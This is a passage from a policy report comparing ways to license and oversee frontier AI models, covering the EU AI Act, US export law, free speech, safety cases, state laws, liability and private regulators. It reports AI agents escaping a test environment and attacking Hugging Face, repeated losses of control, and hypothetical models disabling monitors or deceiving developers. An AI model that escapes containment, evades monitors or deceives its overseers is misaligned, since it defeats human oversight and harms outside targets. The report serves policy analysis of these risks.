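The European Union does not require approval for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the 10²⁵ compute threshold. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

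A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that follow it generally send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, but can sometimes take up to 15 more working days. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act's requirements still apply to both.

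Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these companies, test their models and order a company to restrict or withdraw its model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order could have much the same effect as Lutnick's letter, but the Act sets out the grounds in advance, and the company could challenge the order in the EU's courts.

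The EU's approach avoids delaying harmless models, but officials may first learn about a dangerous one after it goes on sale, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. European officials have also complained about being left out of some tests of frontier models, according to Castro, who favors the more cooperative American approach. They have stronger legal powers than CAISI, but CAISI has had earlier access to some of the most important models.

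### Does the US government have the authority?

A president cannot create a licensing system for AI by executive order alone. A Just Security article on the June order argues that officials would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked them without one. The Commerce Department relied on export law instead.

The law firm Mayer Brown sees several weaknesses in this. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote use of software is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive the weights. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks this power now. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence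 users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide.

The letter also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. That section allows the department to impose temporary controls by letter, but it covers technologies that several agencies have jointly identified after a public comment period. Kessler testified that Anthropic's models had not gone through an interagency review and that none was necessary.

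Courts have not settled these questions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the department's decision to lift the controls may leave the judge with nothing to decide. The 2018 law also exempts export decisions from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court, so a company that sues must show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

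Recent Supreme Court decisions would help a company make that argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In February 2026 it ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. Judges tend to give officials more freedom on national security, but a permanent licensing system for AI would be much safer from legal challenges if it had its own statute.

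### Free speech and model licensing

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Castro compares AI models to books and other publications, which Americans can release without government approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to bear the burden of proof in court, and it required a prompt ruling from a judge. Judges in Bernstein's case over encryption were troubled by the lack of similar safeguards. Anthropic had no such protections in June and had to negotiate.

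These safeguards apply to model licensing only if releasing a model is speech. Source code has some protection as speech, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code. Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is protected. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech.

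Even if model weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the law targeted its function. A licensing rule based on a model's ability to break into computers could be justified in the same way.

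China's requirement that chatbots uphold socialist values would be unconstitutional in the United States, and so, almost certainly, would any license that depended on a model's opinions. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could make similar demands in secret, and points to an earlier order by President Trump against "woke AI". A public list of criteria would make such demands harder to hide.

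Officials may also break the law by using threats, without a formal order, to get a company to restrict speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official accused of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views on guns. If releasing a model is speech, a company could cite Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal as evidence of a threat. But a company that expects to need the government's cooperation for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

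## Changes and alternatives to licensing

In June 2026, US officials restricted one model that was already on sale and another that was ready for release. By then, someone could have stolen either model, and employees could have been using it for weeks. A licensing law could avoid this by requiring licensing decisions at several points during a model's development, or by requiring the developer to prove more at each decision. Governments can also use other tools, such as public reporting, liability and better defenses, alongside licensing or instead of it.

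### Approval in stages

Belfield proposes a second review after the one for the training run. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and a regulator would decide whether the company could release it. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three licenses in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training license for any run above 10²⁵ operations and would have to submit plans for managing the risks and shutting the system down. A data center would need a compute license if it can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes only about 100 H100 chips at top speed. A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application license for the product's stated purpose.

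Staged approval lets officials act before an AI system is stolen or escapes during testing, and it gives them an option between full approval and refusal. Drug trials and California's robotaxi permits work this way, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 came close.

A small release reveals little about rare failures, however. Suppose each of the 20 or so companies that first received GPT-5.6 had given it 1,000 tasks a day for 13 days, and the model had never failed dangerously. By the rule of three, after 260,000 tasks without a dangerous failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 87,000. At a billion tasks a day, that would be about 11,500 dangerous failures daily. The limited release is more valuable for giving defenders time to fix their software.

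More stages also require a regulator with few experts to make more decisions. ControlAI would save time by automatically approving applications that are "substantially similar" to licensed ones and have no significant new abilities. The FDA clears many medical devices in a similar way, and DePuy's metal hips reached patients after a long series of such comparisons.

### Safety cases

A regulator that writes its own list of tests has to keep updating it. With a safety case, the developer has to work out what could go wrong. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not break out of our test network," divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The regulator looks for gaps in the argument. If nobody knows whether the model is safe, the developer has not made its case and cannot proceed.

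In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four ways a developer might argue that a model is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, or outside controls may be strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm, or rely on the judgment of another AI system that people have good reason to trust. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. The last two depend on knowing how a model will behave when nobody is testing it, which researchers cannot yet establish.

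Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. British waters have not had a comparable platform disaster since. But safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

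If a safety case depends on five claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.98⁵). Backups reduce the risk of failure. If a test network fails to contain a model once in 50 attempts and a separate monitor misses one escape in 50, both fail only once in 2,500 attempts, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because a model that is good enough at hacking to leave the network may also be good enough to disable the monitor.

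### Licensing the developer

A regulator could also license the company and let it develop any model under the same conditions. The license would cover how the company protects weights, contains experiments, monitors agents and reports accidents. This would avoid disputes over when an update becomes a new model. It would also let officials see patterns that a review of one model would miss, such as repeated escapes from the same test network.

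In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies rather than models. They suggested basing the rules on a company's annual spending on AI research, with $1 billion as one possible threshold. This would be harder to evade than a compute threshold, since a company that finds a more efficient way to train models still has to pay its researchers.

The FDA tried a similar approach for medical software between 2017 and 2022. Nine companies, including Apple and Johnson & Johnson, let officials assess how they developed and monitored their products. The agency hoped that companies with good practices could release some software with less review. It concluded that it would need new powers from Congress, and it had been able to try the method on only a few devices. The pilot therefore shows little about whether good companies reliably make safe software. Boeing had decades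 of experience and a good reputation when it designed the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

Punishing a licensed developer can also be difficult. Suspending a company's license would stop all its work, including safety research, and might cut off hospitals and businesses that use its older models. Without smaller penalties, such as banning new training runs or making the company's agents work offline, officials might never use their powers.

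### The argument for acting before the science is ready

Nobody can reliably measure how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe. Opponents of licensing conclude that it is too early to require approval. Supporters think the uncertainty is a reason to require it now, because if a government waits for proof of danger, the proof may be a disaster that nobody can undo. They also point out that a company that waits a year loses money and its customers lose a year of benefits, but it can still release the model later, and the government can repeal a bad licensing law.

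ControlAI points out that the chief executives of leading AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction. It proposes banning some kinds of AI, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve other AI systems. The regulator it proposes could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

Drug regulation gives this argument some support. Congress required evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, ten years before British researchers published their trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which many historians consider the first modern randomized trial. So the FDA had to judge drugs long before it had today's methods. Needing approval gave drug companies a reason to pay for better tests, and AI companies might respond the same way.

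In 1938, the FDA could at least test a poison on animals. If an AI regulator has no test that separates dangerous models from safe ones, requiring approval becomes either a formality or a ban. Some supporters would accept a temporary ban, but they should then defend it as a ban and justify its effects on useful models. ControlAI's rule against AI improving other AI would prohibit work that leading companies do every day.

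Laws can also be hard to reverse. The report by Singer and colleagues describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters of licensing are right that waiting is the worse mistake if the harm could be catastrophic. Their argument is strongest where a decision is irreversible and officials know what to check. Both are true of publishing a powerful model's weights, which nobody can recall, and of starting a training run without good security, since officials can inspect the defenses before there is anything to steal. The argument is weaker for a hosted model that its developer can switch off, unless the model could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

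### State laws on reporting and audits

California, New York and Illinois have so far chosen to collect evidence first. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own standards, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, calls this approach "trust but verify."

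Under California's law, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois is the only US jurisdiction to require an independent audit of each company's safety practices, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. The center thinks the three laws form a coherent system that resembles the EU's AI Act.

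These laws avoid the delays of licensing, and a company can revise its framework as the technology changes. AEI considers required transparency the right starting point for that reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus, though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. But none of the three laws requires a company to get state approval before training, using or releasing a model. A company with a vague framework is also less likely to violate it.

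The first public dispute over compliance showed how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

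### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models. Hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint says OpenAI claims it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

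State officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack did not come close to that, although it may have been the clearest warning yet of how a worse one could happen.

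On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. He also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that emerged from his investigation. He accuses the company of refusing to provide details of the incidents.

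In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (San Jose Inside, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also isolated its test environments more strictly, limited their internet access and spent more on monitoring its models' written reasoning.

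Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer the company misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. It would amount to research oversight by a judge, at least four months after the attack.

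Aviation offers a better way to learn from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other workers about errors that might have caused an accident. It has received more than two million, partly because the FAA generally doesn't penalize people who promptly report an unintentional mistake. An AI law could require companies to report every serious escape, including those that hurt nobody, and punish them mainly for hiding escapes. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders don't yet know how many the state has received.

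OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" in a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include independent oversight, enforceable standards and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

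California legislators introduced several bills on December 7. One, AB 1, would station independent evaluators inside frontier companies, strengthen enforcement and lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Another, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model to develop others. Mowshowitz supports both but says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. If both pass, California will have moved from public reporting to direct control of research in about two years.

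### Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, a company decides how careful to be and pays if it gets this wrong, so officials don't have to predict which model will be dangerous. From December 9, 2026, a new EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI. A court can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes the defect too hard for the victim to prove. The court can also consider how the product learns after sale, which reduces Scherer's worry that victims would go uncompensated.

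But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and mostly for injuries and damage to personal property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

The harder problem is a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $100 million. A company with $100 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It might refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

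The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a danger of this kind. If the same experiment had a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident, adding $9 billion in damages for that accident would raise the company's expected cost by the missing $90 million. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's penalty would be 900 times the harm, so legislators would probably have to authorize it.

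Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous practices. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of coverage for each site, and their insurers employ engineers who inspect the plants. After a severe accident, the operators would share further costs up to a total of about $16 billion. But the Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, so this coverage would not be nearly enough for an accident of that size.

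AI insurers have far less experience. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A law requiring coverage that nobody would sell would work like a ban. An insurer's refusal could still be useful information, since insurers have more to lose from underestimating a risk than outside critics do.

### Private regulators

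Governments may struggle to hire enough experts to review AI models themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that governments license private regulators instead. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. To get a license, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieved those results. AI companies would then have to choose a licensed regulator, pay for its services and follow its rules.

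Private regulators would compete for customers, which would encourage them to invent cheaper and better methods. For example, a regulator that oversaw banks might build software to check the banks' AI systems continuously. Private regulators could also work in many countries, while elected governments still decided how much risk to accept. Hadfield and Clark do not expect private regulation to suit every problem.

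Regulatory markets work best when the government can count failures. If the cars a private regulator oversees crash too often, officials can see this and revoke the regulator's license. For catastrophes that have never happened, they would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes expertise they were already short of. Companies might also choose whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy. If five frontier developers each paid the same fee to one private regulator, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income.

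Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues studied this conflict of interest in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors falsely reported that a factory was just within the legal limit. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and their factories cut pollution. An AI law could use the same method, though judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

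California has adopted part of the idea. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a law for certifying independent organizations that review AI models and recommend ways to reduce the risks, according to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Hadfield and Clark's regulators would go further by writing binding rules and penalizing companies that broke them.

### Defenses after an ability spreads

All of these tools mainly affect developers, so they become much less effective once an ability is available in a model that people can download. In 2024 Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that governments should also prepare for that point by making harmful uses harder, blocking attacks that people still attempt and limiting the damage from those that succeed. For example, checks on DNA orders can stop someone who already has a model's instructions for making a virus.

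AI can also help with defense. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

After developers fix a software flaw, users still have to install the patch. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry malware exploited that flaw with a hacking tool stolen from the NSA and infected more than 200,000 computers. It disrupted 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, many of which had not installed the patch. If hospitals are as slow to patch flaws that AI finds, faster discovery will also help attackers.

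Biological defenses take longer to develop than defenses against hacking. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was record speed, but about 1.5 million people had already died. Holding back a dangerous AI ability for six months would therefore do much less to prepare for a new virus than for a new way of hacking.

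### One model with strong hacking ability

Suppose a company trains a model in January that is better at hacking than any before it. Employees start using the model in April, and the company starts selling access to a hosted version in July. In September, during an internal test, agents running on the model escape and spend two days inside another company's computers. Nobody is hurt. The table shows what each tool might require at each point.

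| Tool | Before training | Before internal use | At release | After the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to sell | Nothing | Nothing | Tests and approval | Officials may suspend sales |
| Staged approval | Approval of security and test plans | Hacking tests and limits on tools and internet access | Early access for defenders, then a wider release | Return to an earlier stage |
| Safety case | Evidence that thieves cannot reach the weights | Evidence that the test network will contain the model | Evidence that safeguards will stop skilled attackers | No further tests until the company corrects its argument |
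| Developer license | A valid company license | The same containment rules for every model | No separate approval | Restrictions on the company's other projects too |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework | Summaries of internal risks, but no approval | A public report on the model | Probably no report, since nobody was hurt |
| Liability and insurance | Precautions the insurer demands | Inspections, if the policy allows them | Higher premiums for a riskier product | Compensation, if the victim can prove its claim |
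| Private regulator | Review of the company's plans | Checks on the test network | Tests under the private regulator's rules | An investigation and possible penalties |
| Public defenses | Funding for software repairs | Use of the model to find flaws | Patches for vulnerable systems | Help for the victim and warnings to others |

The license to sell would miss the September incident even if the regulator did its job perfectly in July. The regulator would have tested the commercial version with its safeguards on, but developers often remove those safeguards to find out what a model can do. The company could also keep running internal tests after officials suspended sales.

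The decision before internal use matters most. A regulator could require a test network with no route to the internet, a monitor that the agents cannot reach, and a person who can cut the power within minutes. Skilled hackers could then try to break out of the network before the company installed the model there. If they failed, that would be good evidence that the network could contain the model, but not proof, because the model might be better at hacking than they were. The company could reduce this risk by starting with short tests and few agents.

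The review in January would do more to prevent theft. If the company's defenses could not keep out a criminal gang, a regulator could delay training until the defenses improved. A developer license could achieve the same result with regular inspections, as long as inspectors also came back when the company built a new data center or changed its security.

In July, staged approval could give software makers and hospitals access a month or two before the general public. The delay would be worthwhile only if they used the time to fix flaws and install patches. A safety case could include their progress as evidence, which would give the company a reason to help them.

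After the incident, officials would first have to learn what had happened. SB 53 might not require a report, and the company might not notice the escape before its victim did. If evaluators stationed inside the company had access to the right records, they could tell officials within hours. Under a staged license, a regulator could then stop similar tests the same day, whereas a lawsuit might take months to file and years to finish.

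If the current lag continues, anyone may be able to download an open-weight model with similar hacking ability by the following January or February. Officials could still punish the original developer for the September incident, but that would not protect the next target, whose safety would depend mostly on whether it had installed the patches.
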